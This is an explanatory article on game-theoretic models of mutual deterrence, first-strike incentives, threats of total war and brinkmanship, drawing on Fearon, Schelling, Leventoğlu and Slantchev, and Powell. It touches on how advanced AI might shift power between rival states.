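# Mutual deterrence between AI-armed states under threats of total war

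## Deterrence, armed peace and total war

Mutual deterrence is a relation between rivals in which each refrains from attacking the other because it expects to lose more than it would gain. Suppose two neighbouring states, A and B, claim the same province. Each has missiles that could wreck most of the other's airfields and barracks in a morning, so whichever fires first gains a large early advantage. Each also has enough reserves, factories and territory to fight on for years after such an attack. No court or police force can hold either to a treaty. Attacking may look worthwhile to A if it expects B to seek terms after a week, but not if it expects B to fight until one of the two states collapses, because A would then stand to lose far more than the province is worth. A peace that lasts because each side stays armed and ready to punish an attack is called an armed peace, and the kind discussed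 here depends on each side expecting the other to fight to the end.

### Striking first and striking back

B can deter A by punishment or by denial. Deterrence by punishment prevents an attack by threatening harm greater than the attacker's gain. Missiles aimed at A's cities are an example, and so is a threat of total war. Deterrence by denial reduces the attacker's hopes of success, for example by putting concrete shelters over B's airfields. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes the defender as letting the attacker try and promising that the attempt will fail.

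A first strike opens a war, usually to destroy the other side's weapons before they can be fired. A second strike is the victim's retaliation with whatever weapons survive. A state has a second-strike capability when it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. The political scientist James Fearon gives North Korea as a clear example in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Its population is less than half of South Korea's and about 7 percent of that of the United States. Before nuclear weapons, such a state would have needed a powerful ally to survive a determined attack by a major power. Now North Korea can threaten an invader's cities without first defeating the invader's army. Thousands of extra American warheads change little so long as some North Korean warheads would survive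 a first strike.

Strategists use "stability" in two senses. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first during a crisis, and arms-race stability means that neither gains by a rapid build-up. A measure that improves one can weaken the other. In *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) pointed out that worry about surprise attack can reverse the usual advice on disarmament, and used a ceiling on missile numbers as the example. Suppose, for illustration, that each missile fired destroys one enemy missile nine times in ten. A first strike would leave the victim about 2 missiles if each side had 20, and about 20 if each had 200. The lower ceiling is cheaper, but it may leave the victim too few missiles to retaliate effectively, and so make a first strike tempting.

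A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a preemptive attack is launched because the attacker thinks the rival is about to strike. If B stands its missiles down, A loses its reason for a preemptive attack but still has a reason for a preventive one, because it fears how strong B will be in five years.

### What "total war" means here

In ordinary use, "total war" describes a society devoted to war. *Controversy* (Segesser 2014), an encyclopedia article on the history of the term, traces it to France during the First World War, where the right-wing writer Léon Daudet used it for a struggle that included politics, industry, trade and banking. Historians have since looked for total aims, methods, mobilisation and control, but have never agreed on a definition.

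Total war here has the narrower meaning of a war fought until one side collapses, with no negotiated settlement. A limited war ends in a settlement while both sides could still fight. Both definitions come from Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, whose model explains how a threat to fight on can deter surprise attack. Under these definitions, a war between two fully mobilised societies is limited if they sign terms with their armies still in the field, and even a three-week war is total if it ends with one side's collapse. The French prime minister Georges Clemenceau came close to this meaning in 1917, when he promised a *guerre intégrale* and rejected a compromise peace.

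Most wars are limited in this sense. Leventoğlu and Slantchev count 67 of 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991 as ending short of total military victory. Little more than a third were fought to the end, and a state that threatens to fight that way may face a rival who knows this.

### Why states fight when a deal would leave both better off

War destroys people and property, and both sides know this beforehand. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why they sometimes fight anyway. In his example, two players can agree on how to divide $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of taking it all. Fighting is then worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20), so any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both than war.

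In general, let *p* be A's chance of winning, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the two sides' losses from fighting, as fractions of the stakes. War is worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. Both sides do better than war under any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. This interval is the bargaining range, and its width, *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, is the total that war would waste. In *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes, Slantchev (2014) adds that even a state certain to lose a war may keep something in a negotiated deal, because the winner would also suffer losses in defeating it.

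The argument assumes that the sides can divide the stakes and do not enjoy gambling with their survival. Under these assumptions, greed, grievance and the lack of a world government are not enough to explain a war. An explanation must also show what keeps the two sides from reaching a deal inside the range.

One answer is private information. If each player feels sure of winning, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. Rational players could both believe this only if each knew something the other did not, such as a new weapon or a secret plan. They cannot easily resolve the disagreement by sharing what they know, because a state that wants a better deal has reason to exaggerate, so its rival has reason to doubt its claims. An honest state may also keep quiet, because explaining how it would win can spoil the plan.

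The other answer is a commitment problem, in which a deal or threat fails because everyone can see that its maker will not want to carry it out later. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. A long relationship doesn't help, because the victim of a broken promise is dead and cannot retaliate.

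Suppose whoever attacks first in the $100 game wins 80 percent of the time. A surprise attack is now worth $60 to either player ($80 less the $20 cost), so each needs at least $60 to stay peaceful, and together they need $120. Some peaceful splits would still be better for both players than fighting, but every split leaves at least one of them with less than $60 and so with a reason to attack. In Fearon's terms, peace cannot enforce itself when striking first instead of second raises A's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Here it raises that chance by 0.6, from 0.2 to 0.8, and the costs add up to 0.4.

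If the cost of war rises from $20 to $50 a side and the first-strike advantage stays the same, a surprise attack is worth only $30, and every split between $30 and $70 holds again. Threatening total war is attractive because a longer and more destructive war makes striking first less worthwhile. But the $50 now depends on how long the victim chooses to keep fighting rather than on weapons, and a victim that has already been struck may prefer to settle.

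Fearon did not think that first-strike advantages often cause war on their own. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of attacking first, but they had stayed at peace until then while having the same military technology. He thought it more plausible that such advantages narrow the bargaining range, so that bluffing or a stubborn dispute can more easily close it. He also thought that preventive motives had been more important historically than first-strike advantages.

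Scholars have proposed other reasons why bargains fail. Some stakes, such as a throne, seem impossible to split, but Fearon noted that states can usually add money or link one issue to another, and Powell (2006) argued that such cases are really commitment problems. Slantchev lists a reason more relevant here, that peace itself may be expensive. If a state must spend enough every year on arms to hold its border, a war that removes the rival can look cheaper than guarding against it forever.

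Commitment is still the main problem in surprise attack. Leventoğlu and Slantchev observe that states are uncertain about one another in almost every crisis, yet few crises become wars. They also doubt that opponents need years of fighting to learn each other's strength. The gunslingers' problem arises even when nothing is hidden, and better intelligence would only confirm to each that the other is tempted. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to AI and also finds the commitment problem more dangerous.

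### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Fear of being attacked first might start a war that neither side wants. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a paper for the research institute RAND, Schelling (1958) asked whether this could happen between rational players. In his example, an armed householder goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or may think the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on without end.

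Schelling valued peace at 1 for each side, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, being the victim of one at −0.5, and a simultaneous attack at 0. Peace is therefore the best outcome for both. He then added a known chance that a side attacks when it should not, through madness, a mistake or an accident, and recalculated the value of each choice. When this chance is the same for both sides, the results are as follows.

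| Chance that each side attacks when it should not | Value of choosing to hold back | Value of choosing to attack while the other chooses to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Below one half, both sides hold back, and the danger of war stays at the level of the original accidents. Above it, both attack at once. Both also attack if only one side is above the threshold. If B is dangerously erratic, A attacks in self-defence, and B, foreseeing this, attacks as well. The danger of war therefore jumps at the threshold, rather than building through the spiral of mutual fear that Schelling had been looking for.

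A spiral of fear does appear once the players depend on imperfect warning. Operators who insist on strong evidence may miss a bomber, while those who accept weak evidence may mistake a seagull for one. A state that grows more afraid will accept weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to "retaliate" by mistake and gives its rival good reason to grow more afraid too. Both would be safer if both demanded stronger evidence, but neither can easily see what standard the other's operators use.

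The first-strike advantage alone may not explain instability. In later work, *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, Powell (1989) studied games that remain completely stable even though striking first gives a better outcome than striking second. Stability in these games depends on several conditions together, only one of which is the size of the advantage.

### Equilibrium and credible threats

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each side, in which neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. When the chance of accident in Schelling's game is 0.2, it is an equilibrium for both sides to hold back, but it is also an equilibrium for both to attack, because a state that expects an attack only hurts itself by waiting. Schelling assumed that the players would recognise the peaceful equilibrium as better for both and choose it.

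An equilibrium can also rest on a bluff. Suppose B announces that it will fight to its last soldier if A attacks, and A stays at home. Neither gains by changing course, and because A never attacks, B never has to show whether it meant what it said. Game theorists call B's threat credible only if B would still prefer fighting on to its other choices once A had attacked. An equilibrium in which every threat passes this test is called "subgame-perfect". Leventoğlu and Slantchev also require that the two sides have no shared reason to bargain the threat away when the time comes to carry it out.

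Carrying out a threat usually hurts the side that made it, so states try to commit themselves in advance to carrying it out. Schelling's example is the American force in Europe during the Cold War. Its acknowledged purpose was to convince Moscow that a war there would involve the United States whether or not Washington wanted to join.

### Which states, and where AI comes in

The states are rivals with large armed forces, most of them with nuclear weapons, that also build or use advanced AI. Kreps and colleagues mainly consider the United States and China. The basic logic does not require nuclear weapons, though they make total war far more destructive.

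AI may affect retaliatory forces by helping an attacker find submarines and mobile launchers. It may also affect early warning (the satellites, radars and analysis a state uses to detect an attack) by changing the content and speed of its warnings. These changes could alter the advantage of striking first and the risk of a false alarm, as in Schelling's example of seagulls mistaken for an attack.

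AI may also speed up shifts in power. Some strategists expect a lead in AI to grow quickly into superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They fear this could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. A state that expects to fall behind in this way has a motive for preventive action even if its expectation is wrong because, as Karl Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology.

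A rival can bomb or sabotage compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening such attacks. Open bombing would leave little doubt about who was responsible, but a cyberattack or covert sabotage might leave the target unsure. A state that does not know who struck it cannot easily threaten total war in return.

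## How the threat of a fight to the end deters surprise attack

In Fearon's $100 game, raising the cost of war from $20 to $50 a side made peace possible again, even though whoever attacked first still won 80 percent of the time. That cost was fixed, but between real states it depends on how long the two sides keep fighting, and so on what the victim does after the first blow. Leventoğlu and Slantchev included this choice in their model. They treat war as a series of battles. The two sides can negotiate before each battle, and either side can use whatever it gains in a settlement to attack again.

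### A war made of battles

Suppose A and B dispute a province worth 12 units, and each has 30 units of its own resources. These resources are everything a state could spend on fighting or enjoy in peace. The total at stake, *S*, is 72 units.

Each period of the game has two rounds. In the first, the bargaining round, A and B may agree on any division of all 72 units, including the resources they already hold, and they carry it out immediately. If they fail to agree, each keeps what it has. In the second round, each decides whether to attack without seeing the other's choice. If neither attacks, the game ends in peace. If at least one attacks, there is a battle, which can represent any stretch of fighting without negotiation, such as a summer campaign. A battle costs each side 1 unit, so the joint cost, *C*, is 2.

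A battle may also end the war. From here on, *p* is the chance that a battle ends with one side's collapse, not A's chance of winning a whole war. If the two states are evenly matched and *p* is 0.18, the chances in each battle are as follows.

| Who attacks | Chance that A collapses | Chance that B collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 9% | 9% |
| Only A | 0% | 18% |
| Only B | 18% | 0% |

A side that collapses gets nothing, and the victor takes everything that remains, which is 70 units after one battle. If neither side collapses, a new period begins with 2 units fewer to divide. A side that no longer has the resources for a battle also collapses, so the war cannot go on forever.

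### What a surprise attack is worth

Suppose A and B agree to split everything equally, 36 units each. If they fought openly until one collapsed, the war would last about 5.55 battles on average and waste 11.1 units, leaving 60.9 for the victor. Each side is equally likely to win, so an open war to the end is worth about 30.45 units to each, and both prefer the split.

But B holds back in peacetime, and A can exploit that with a surprise attack. The 9 percent of cases in which A would have collapsed in the first battle then become victories worth 70 units each. This raises the value of fighting by 6.3, to 36.75, which is more than the 36 A gets by keeping its word. If the first battle is indecisive, A loses the advantage of surprise and the war continues on even terms.

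B can make the same calculation. A division will therefore keep the peace only if it gives each side at least as much as it could win by a surprise attack on a rival who trusts the deal, and not just more than it would get from open war. Those two minimum shares add up to 73.5 units, and there are only 72, so no division can keep both sides peaceful.

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) treats the advantage of striking first as a case of rapidly shifting power. A state that does not strike first gives its rival the advantage at once, much as a declining state does when it lets a rising one overtake it.

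### Why the longest war is the strongest punishment

Whether a surprise attack is worthwhile depends on what the attacker expects to happen after the first battle. Suppose the two states are slightly poorer, with 30 units each, and the other numbers stay the same. If A expects B to accept an equal split of whatever is left after one battle, a surprise attack is worth 34.2 units to A, more than the 30 it already has. If A expects B to fight until one of them collapses, an attack with the same weapons and the same odds in the first battle is worth 29.7, so A does better not to attack.

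Each further battle that the victim is ready to fight lowers the combined value the two sides can expect from war by the damage that battle would do, times the chance that the war reaches it. A threat to fight until exhaustion therefore deters more strongly than any threat to stop sooner. If peace is impossible even when both sides believe this threat, no weaker threat can make it possible.

The war can last only until one side runs out of resources. Leventoğlu and Slantchev measure a side's staying power, which they call its resolve, by dividing its resources by the amount it loses in each battle. The war can last longest, and the threat is therefore strongest, when both sides have equal resolve, even if their resources differ. For example, if each battle takes 1 unit from A and 2 units from B, they can fight longest when B has twice as much as A.

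Unequal staying power can end a peace that would otherwise hold. If A held 48 of the 60 units and B held 12, B would be exhausted after at most 12 battles instead of 30. The expected waste of a fight to the end would fall from 11.1 units to 10.1, below the two sides' combined gain from surprise, which would still be 10.4. B would also have little to lose and much to gain. In the model, A can solve this by giving B some of its resources in the bargaining round, but a real state would have to strengthen a rival it does not trust.

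Leventoğlu and Slantchev point out that a state could also punish an attacker without a long war, by fighting more intensely, choosing different targets or, at the extreme, using nuclear weapons. Some of these methods may hurt the attacker without raising the victim's own losses in proportion, which would make deterrence easier than it is in the model, provided the victim still has the means to use them.

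### When even a believed threat fails

The calculation for the 72 units works for any numbers. Let *T* = *S*/*C*, where *S* is the two sides' total resources and *C* is the amount of resources they use up together in one battle. *T* is the largest number of battles they could fight if they first divided their resources so that both could last equally long.

In a total war of up to *T* battles, the first battle is certain, the second happens with probability 1 − *p*, the third with probability (1 − *p*)², and so on. The expected number of battles is therefore [1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>]/*p*, and each one wastes *C*.

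Each side's gain from surprise is the chance of collapse it avoids in the first battle, times the *S* − *C* units that a victor would then take. The two sides' chances add up to *p*, so their combined gain is *p*(*S* − *C*).

An open war to the end would leave the two sides with *S* minus the waste. Adding the gain from surprise gives the least they would jointly accept in return for staying peaceful. That exceeds *S* whenever the gain from surprise is greater than the waste of war:

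*p*(*S* − *C*) > *C*[1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>]/*p*

Multiplying both sides by *p*/*C* and rearranging gives Leventoğlu and Slantchev's condition for certain war:

*p*²(*T* − 1) + (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup> > 1

This is close to Fearon's condition, in which peace fails when the first-strike advantage exceeds the combined costs of war, but here the costs come from the number of battles the states expect to fight. When the left side of the condition is above 1, at least one battle is certain. When it is 1 or less, peace is possible between states with similar staying power, but only if each believes the other would fight on instead of renegotiating.

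| *S* | *C* | *p* | *T* | Combined gain from surprise | Expected waste of total war | Left side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 2 | 0.18 | 36 | 12.60 | 11.10 | 1.135 | War certain |
| 72 | 4 | 0.18 | 18 | 12.24 | 21.60 | 0.579 | Peace possible |
| 60 | 2 | 0.18 | 30 | 10.44 | 11.08 | 0.942 | Peace possible |
| 60 | 2 | 0.20 | 30 | 11.60 | 9.99 | 1.161 | War certain |

The first two rows differ only in how much each battle destroys. Doubling that amount halves the number of battles the states could fight, but they would still expect to fight more than five, each twice as destructive. A surprise attack is then worth only about 31.3 units to either side, well below an equal share of 36. More destructive weapons can therefore make peace possible where it otherwise would not be.

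These weapons help only if they do not also make battles much more decisive. If they raised *p* from 0.18 to 0.25, the left side would be 1.068 and war would be certain again. The attacker must also suffer its share of the losses. In the model, an attacker suffers the same losses in a battle as it would if both sides had been ready. A weapon that harmed only an unprepared victim would make surprise more attractive.

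A different model gives a similar result. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2017) study two risk-averse players bargaining over a contested resource. When losses from conflict are small and moving first brings a large advantage, aggression by one player makes the other more aggressive. Otherwise, it makes the other more cautious.

In the last two rows, raising *p* by only two percentage points ends the peace. The parameter governs battles in which both sides are ready as well as surprise attacks. Raising it increases the gain from surprise from 10.44 to 11.60 and also ends a total war sooner, which cuts the expected waste from 11.08 to 9.99. Either change alone would have made war certain.

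Trager's *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024) describes a large literature holding that war is more likely when attackers have the advantage, because states that want to change the status quo expect to succeed and states content with it may attack out of fear. In the armed-peace model, weapons that end wars quickly are dangerous even if they favour neither attacker nor defender, because they weaken the threat of a long war.

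### Why richer stakes make peace harder

In the model, rich states find it harder to deter each other, even though they can threaten longer wars. With *p* at 0.18, a total war lasts about five and a half battles on average whether the two sides can afford 36 battles or 360, because one of them usually collapses long before the money runs out. The thirty-sixth battle adds only about 0.002 units to the expected waste, which can never exceed *C*/*p*, or 11.1 units here. The gain from surprise has no such ceiling, because the victor takes everything and richer states have more to take. If the two states had 144 units instead of 72, the combined gain from surprise would roughly double, to 25.6, while the expected waste of total war would hardly change.

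For any *p*, even a fully believed threat of total war therefore cannot keep the peace once wealth exceeds a certain level. This level is close to *T* = 1 + 1/*p*², so a small increase in *p* lowers it a great deal.

| Chance that a battle ends in collapse (*p*) | Average battles in a total war at the threshold | Smallest *T* at which war is certain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10.0 | 101 |
| 0.18 | 5.5 | 32 |
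| 0.20 | 5.0 | 26 |
| 0.30 | 3.3 | 12 |

The prospects for peace depend on the states' wealth relative to the cost of a battle. If two states became ten times richer and every battle also became ten times more expensive, *T* and the prospects for peace would stay the same. Growth is dangerous when wealth rises faster than the cost of battles.

The value of the province matters only as part of *S*. In the first example it is 12 units out of 72, and an attacker is tempted mostly by the other state itself. If A gave up the whole province without a fight, a victor could still take 72 units. The model therefore describes rivals who could conquer each other better than it describes states with a border quarrel and no prospect of taking the other's capital.

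### Fighting to the end

A war that is certain to start need not become total. Every battle uses up resources, so *T* falls as the war goes on, and eventually the condition for certain war no longer holds. Surprise remains as effective as it was at the start, but there is less to win by it. In the first case, five battles would bring *T* down from 36 to 31 and the left side of the condition to 0.974. However, there is a 63 percent chance that one of the states collapses within those five battles.

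If the stakes are high enough and battles decisive enough, however, the two sides never settle. The reasoning starts at the end of the war. Suppose B can fight only one more battle, A can fight many, and 42 units remain, of which the next battle will destroy 2. If both fight, A wins unless it collapses in this battle, because B will be exhausted afterwards. A has a 91 percent chance of taking 40 units, which is worth 36.4, so it will not accept a deal that leaves B more than 5.6. But a surprise attack would give B an 18 percent chance of taking the 40 units, which is worth 7.2, so no deal satisfies both sides and they fight.

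One battle earlier, both sides know that the last battle is coming, and there is more left to win by surprise. Under the right conditions no deal is possible then either, and the same argument applies to every earlier stage, back to the first day of the war. The two sides fight until one collapses in battle or runs out of resources, without ever agreeing on a new division. The proof in Leventoğlu and Slantchev's 2006 working paper covers wars of any length when *p* is at least one half and the stakes are large enough. Such wars can also occur when *p* is lower. In slides from the same year, Leventoğlu and Slantchev set *p* at 0.30, gave the two sides the same 72 units, and found that the sides fight at every stage. Each side can then be quite sure that the other will fight to the end, but this certainty does not prevent the war.

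### How much depends on the assumptions

In the model, surprise helps in only one battle. Leventoğlu and Slantchev defend this assumption by noting that the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 and the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973 both achieved surprise, but neither decided the war. Surprise has sometimes been decisive, as when the Spartans destroyed the Athenian fleet at Aegospotami and ended the Peloponnesian War. The model allows for this because any battle may end in collapse.

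The assumption that the attacker's advantage lasts only one battle still matters a great deal. In the safest of the four cases above, *C* is 4 and the waste of total war is almost twice the gain from surprise. If the attacker keeps its advantage for a second battle, the combined gain from surprise rises from 12.24 to 21.69. This exceeds the expected waste of 21.60, so war becomes certain. A first strike that cripples the victim's missiles or command posts could easily help the attacker for longer than one battle. The threat of a long war therefore deters only if the victim can recover quickly enough to fight on roughly even terms.

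Another assumption of the model is that the victor absorbs everything the loser has left. With 72 units and *C* at 2, war was certain under that assumption, but an equal split can hold if the victor captures less than about 96 percent and the war destroys the rest. If the victor captures half, a surprise attack is worth about 27.6 units, less than the 36 each side has in peace. With *p* at 0.18, no amount of wealth makes war certain if the victor captures less than about 69 percent. Greater wealth therefore endangers peace only when the victor can capture a large share of what the loser has left.

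A war between nuclear powers would probably leave the victor little to loot. The victor might still value being rid of a dangerous rival, which would work like extra loot in the model. Complete victory is also unusual in wars between states. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) note in *Causes of War*, a survey of formal models, that civil wars often continue until one side is utterly defeated. This part of the model may therefore fit a civil war, in which the winner takes over the whole country, better than a war between great powers.

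In the model, resources let a side fight longer but do not improve its chances in any one battle, so handing resources to a rival is safer than it would be in practice. Baliga and Sjöström call the danger of such concessions "Ethelred's trap", after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave, only for them to come back for more. Suppose B holds a tenth of a territory, each side would lose the equivalent of another tenth in a war, and B's chance of winning is 0.5 plus 0.4 times its share of the territory. Because every concession also makes B stronger, B will attack unless it gets at least two thirds of the territory. A would rather fight than let B hold more than 64 percent. No division satisfies both sides, so they go to war even though neither gains anything by striking first.

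The trap is weaker if B can make promises that hold for a short time and B's strength grows smoothly with its share. A can then keep the peace by making one small concession after another. This may fail if a single concession, such as a mountain pass or a fortress, suddenly makes B much stronger.

The armed-peace model also assumes that both sides know everything about each other. Baliga and Sjöström consider a case in which there is a first-strike advantage and each state alone knows how reluctant it is to attack. A few states might attack whatever the other did. A state that is only slightly reluctant then attacks for fear of facing one of those few, which gives a more reluctant state reason to attack as well. Under some assumptions the fear spreads until every kind of state attacks, although all of them would prefer mutual peace. Schelling looked for this spiral but did not find it when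 he gave both players a known chance of an unprovoked attack. Two states with enough resources and resolve to deter each other in the armed-peace model could still fall into this spiral.

Finally, the model has only two states. A third could strengthen deterrence by joining the victim or by waiting, since a victor with few resources left would face a fresh rival. It could also join the attacker and shorten the war. Baliga and Sjöström observe that alliances can be offensive as well as defensive, and that with several states a division is secure only if no coalition would gain by attacking another. They cite Jordan (2006), which studies a world where wealth is power and war costs nothing. If states in that world consider only immediate gains, peace can last only when one or two powers dominate. Many arrangements with more than two powers can be stable if states also consider what their partners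 might do to them next.

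## Whether a threat to fight to the end can be believed

In the armed-peace model, two states with 30 units each can stay at peace if each believes that the other would answer a surprise attack with total war. But after the first battle, each further battle destroys 2 units that the two sides could have shared. Both would gain by stopping, and an attacker who foresees this will not expect a long war. Neither state can therefore convincingly threaten a war long enough to deter an attack, which Leventoğlu and Slantchev see as the main obstacle to an armed peace.

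### Threats that both sides would bargain away

A threat of total war can be credible by the ordinary test, because neither side would gain by stopping alone. If B expects A to attack, holding back would double B's chance of collapse from 9 to 18 percent, and A faces the same choice.

The two sides do have a reason to agree to stop, so Leventoğlu and Slantchev use a stricter test from the economists Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin. A threat is renegotiation-proof if, when the time comes to carry it out, no other workable arrangement would make at least one side better off and neither worse off. An arrangement is workable only if neither side would gain by breaking it with another surprise attack. A therefore can't count on a settlement after one battle, because with 58 units left neither side could trust the other to keep it, but A can count on the war stopping as soon as a deal would hold.

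These two states reach that point after six battles, when 48 units are left. Because neither expects the other to fight past the sixth battle, a surprise attack is worth about 31.4 units, more than the 30 that A has in peace, and the states go to war. A believed threat of total war would have kept them at peace.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev's main example is the 72-unit war, in which each side has 30 units of its own and the two dispute a prize worth 12. The war can last up to 30 periods. The table gives the value of a surprise attack to either side at several points in the war. A settlement can hold only if that value is no more than half of what is left.

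| Battles already fought | Units left | Equal share | Surprise attack, if both expect total war | Surprise attack, if both expect to settle when they can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 36 | 36.75 | 37.26 |
| 5 | 62 | 31 | 30.86 | 32.23 |
| 11 | 50 | 25 | 23.80 | 28.32 |
| 12 | 48 | 24 | 22.63 | 23.97 |
| 13 | 46 | 23 | 21.46 | 23.09 |
| 19 | 34 | 17 | 14.51 | 16.84 |

A threat of total war, if believed, would be strong enough to allow peace from period 6, after five battles, but renegotiation-proof threats are not strong enough until period 13, after twelve battles. There is about a 91 percent chance (1 − 0.82<sup>12</sup>) that one of the two states is destroyed before they can settle in period 13.

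By period 13 the war has consumed 24 units in a dispute over a prize worth 12. Splitting the prize equally leaves each side with 24 units, but a side that had given up the prize at the start would have kept its 30. Each battle was still worth fighting when it came, because past losses could not be recovered and only future gains and losses mattered.

If each side starts with 25 units instead of 30, a believed threat of total war could prevent the war. Without a believed threat, the two sides fight up to seven battles, and there is a 75 percent chance that one of them collapses. If each side starts with 35 units, they must fight 17 battles before they can settle.

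### Why settlement is possible only at certain moments

The two sides can negotiate in every period, but a deal would hold only in periods 13, 20, 24, 27 and 29. This is because any deal depends on the punishment for breaking it, which lasts only until the next period in which a deal would hold.

Suppose 50 units are left in the period just before a possible settlement. If A accepts a share of 25 and then attacks, it has an 18 percent chance of taking the 48 units that survive the battle. Otherwise the two sides settle for 24 each. The attack is worth 0.18 × 48 + 0.82 × 24, or about 28.3 units. That is more than 25, so A would break the deal. Peace is impossible in this period because A expects a settlement after the battle if its attack fails.

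With 48 units left, the two sides can settle because both fear a much longer war. If they miss this chance, they must fight seven more battles, until 34 units remain, before they get another. That risk lowers the value of a surprise attack to 23.97 units, just under the equal share of 24, so a deal holds.

The opportunities to settle come closer together as the war goes on, with gaps of seven, four, three and two periods, because there is less to win by surprise and so a shorter war is enough of a punishment. The exact timing should not be taken literally, since raising *p* from 0.18 to 0.181 would make the first settlement possible one battle earlier, at 50 units.

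The test may also be unrealistic, because it assumes that two governments that have just fought a battle can find a better bargain and jointly recognise that it would hold. After a real surprise attack, the victim's leaders may be dead, its communications cut and its public set on revenge. An attacker who thinks a settlement will be hard to reach has more to fear than the attacker in the model. Leventoğlu and Slantchev add that a state could benefit from hiding its wish to negotiate, although it would have to look determined to fight to the end while remaining able to make peace. They suspect that democracies may find this especially hard, because voters want short wars.

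### The threat that leaves something to chance

Nuclear weapons make a threat to fight to the end even harder to believe. A state gains nothing by destroying an attacker's cities after losing its own, and if it strikes while its cities still stand, it invites their destruction. Schelling suggested in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a state can threaten to do something that might lead to nuclear war through accident, panic or a local commander's mistake, rather than threaten to start one on purpose. The usual illustration is two mountaineers tied together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, where either might slip. Using such shared risk to make a rival give way is called brinkmanship.

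Suppose state A would lose 10 units by giving way in a dispute, state B would lose 20, and each would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. Neither would choose war over giving way. But to avoid giving way, A would accept up to a 1 percent risk of war, and B up to 2 percent. If the two sides raise the risk step by step, A gives up first. If both had known these limits in advance, A would never have begun, so such a contest happens only when there is some doubt about which side cares more.

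The same reasoning applies to the threat of a long war. In the 60-unit example, a surprise attack is worth 34.2 units to A if it expects B to settle after a single battle. If each battle may also set off a nuclear war, which both sides value at −100, a chance of about 3.2 percent brings the value of the attack below 30. B then no longer has to convince A that it would fight on for years, because even a short war is dangerous enough to deter A. This works only if the danger is real, which means B faces it too.

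Standard accounts of brinkmanship give almost no role to armies. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, instead assumes that a state that brings more force to a dispute improves its military position but also raises the risk of disaster. In his model, the challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolved side.

#### The Cuban missile crisis

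In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy considered air strikes and an invasion, but first imposed a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles. Neither he nor the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted a nuclear war, but they soon lost control of events. On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's approval, and another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. American ships dropped signalling charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles.

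The Cuban missile crisis fits Schelling's account well. The blockade did not commit Kennedy to nuclear war, but each day it lasted gave nervous crews on ships and aircraft more chances to start one. Kennedy also faced the trade-off in Powell's model. An invasion would have used America's military advantage in the Caribbean more fully than a blockade, but with a greater risk of nuclear war.

Fear of an accident may not have been the only reason Khrushchev retreated in the Cuban missile crisis. The United States had overwhelming conventional forces near Cuba. Kennedy also promised publicly not to invade the island and agreed privately to remove American missiles from Turkey. *Threading the Needle* (2025) gives more weight to conventional forces in nuclear crises generally, arguing that a state coerces a nuclear-armed rival partly by having a conventional option that can succeed without reaching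 the level of escalation the state wants to avoid. On that account, Khrushchev would have feared losing the missiles to an American attack even if nobody blundered.

### Conventional forces under nuclear risk

The risk of nuclear war can deter a defender from fighting as well as an attacker from attacking. In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, Schram (2025) examined which effect is stronger. In his model, a defender first chooses its conventional forces, which set its chance of winning a war. A challenger then decides whether to try to seize an asset, and the defender decides whether to fight for it. A war may end in victory for either side or in an accidental nuclear exchange. Evenly matched armies take longer to finish a war, so they run a greater nuclear risk than unequal ones.

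For deterrence to work, the defender must be strong enough to be willing to fight, and the war must look bad enough to the challenger. The table compares wars without nuclear risk to wars in which that risk is about 1 in 1,000 per month. It assumes that each side loses 12.5 units per month of fighting, that an evenly matched war lasts two and a half months on average, and that each side would lose 5,000 units in a nuclear war.

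| Value of the asset to each side | Nuclear risk | Chance of winning at which the defender will fight | Chance of a defender's victory that deters the challenger | Chance of winning the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 a month | 43% | 57% | 57% |
| 40 | None | 68% | 32% | 68% |
| 40 | 1 in 1,000 a month | 77% | 23% | 77% |

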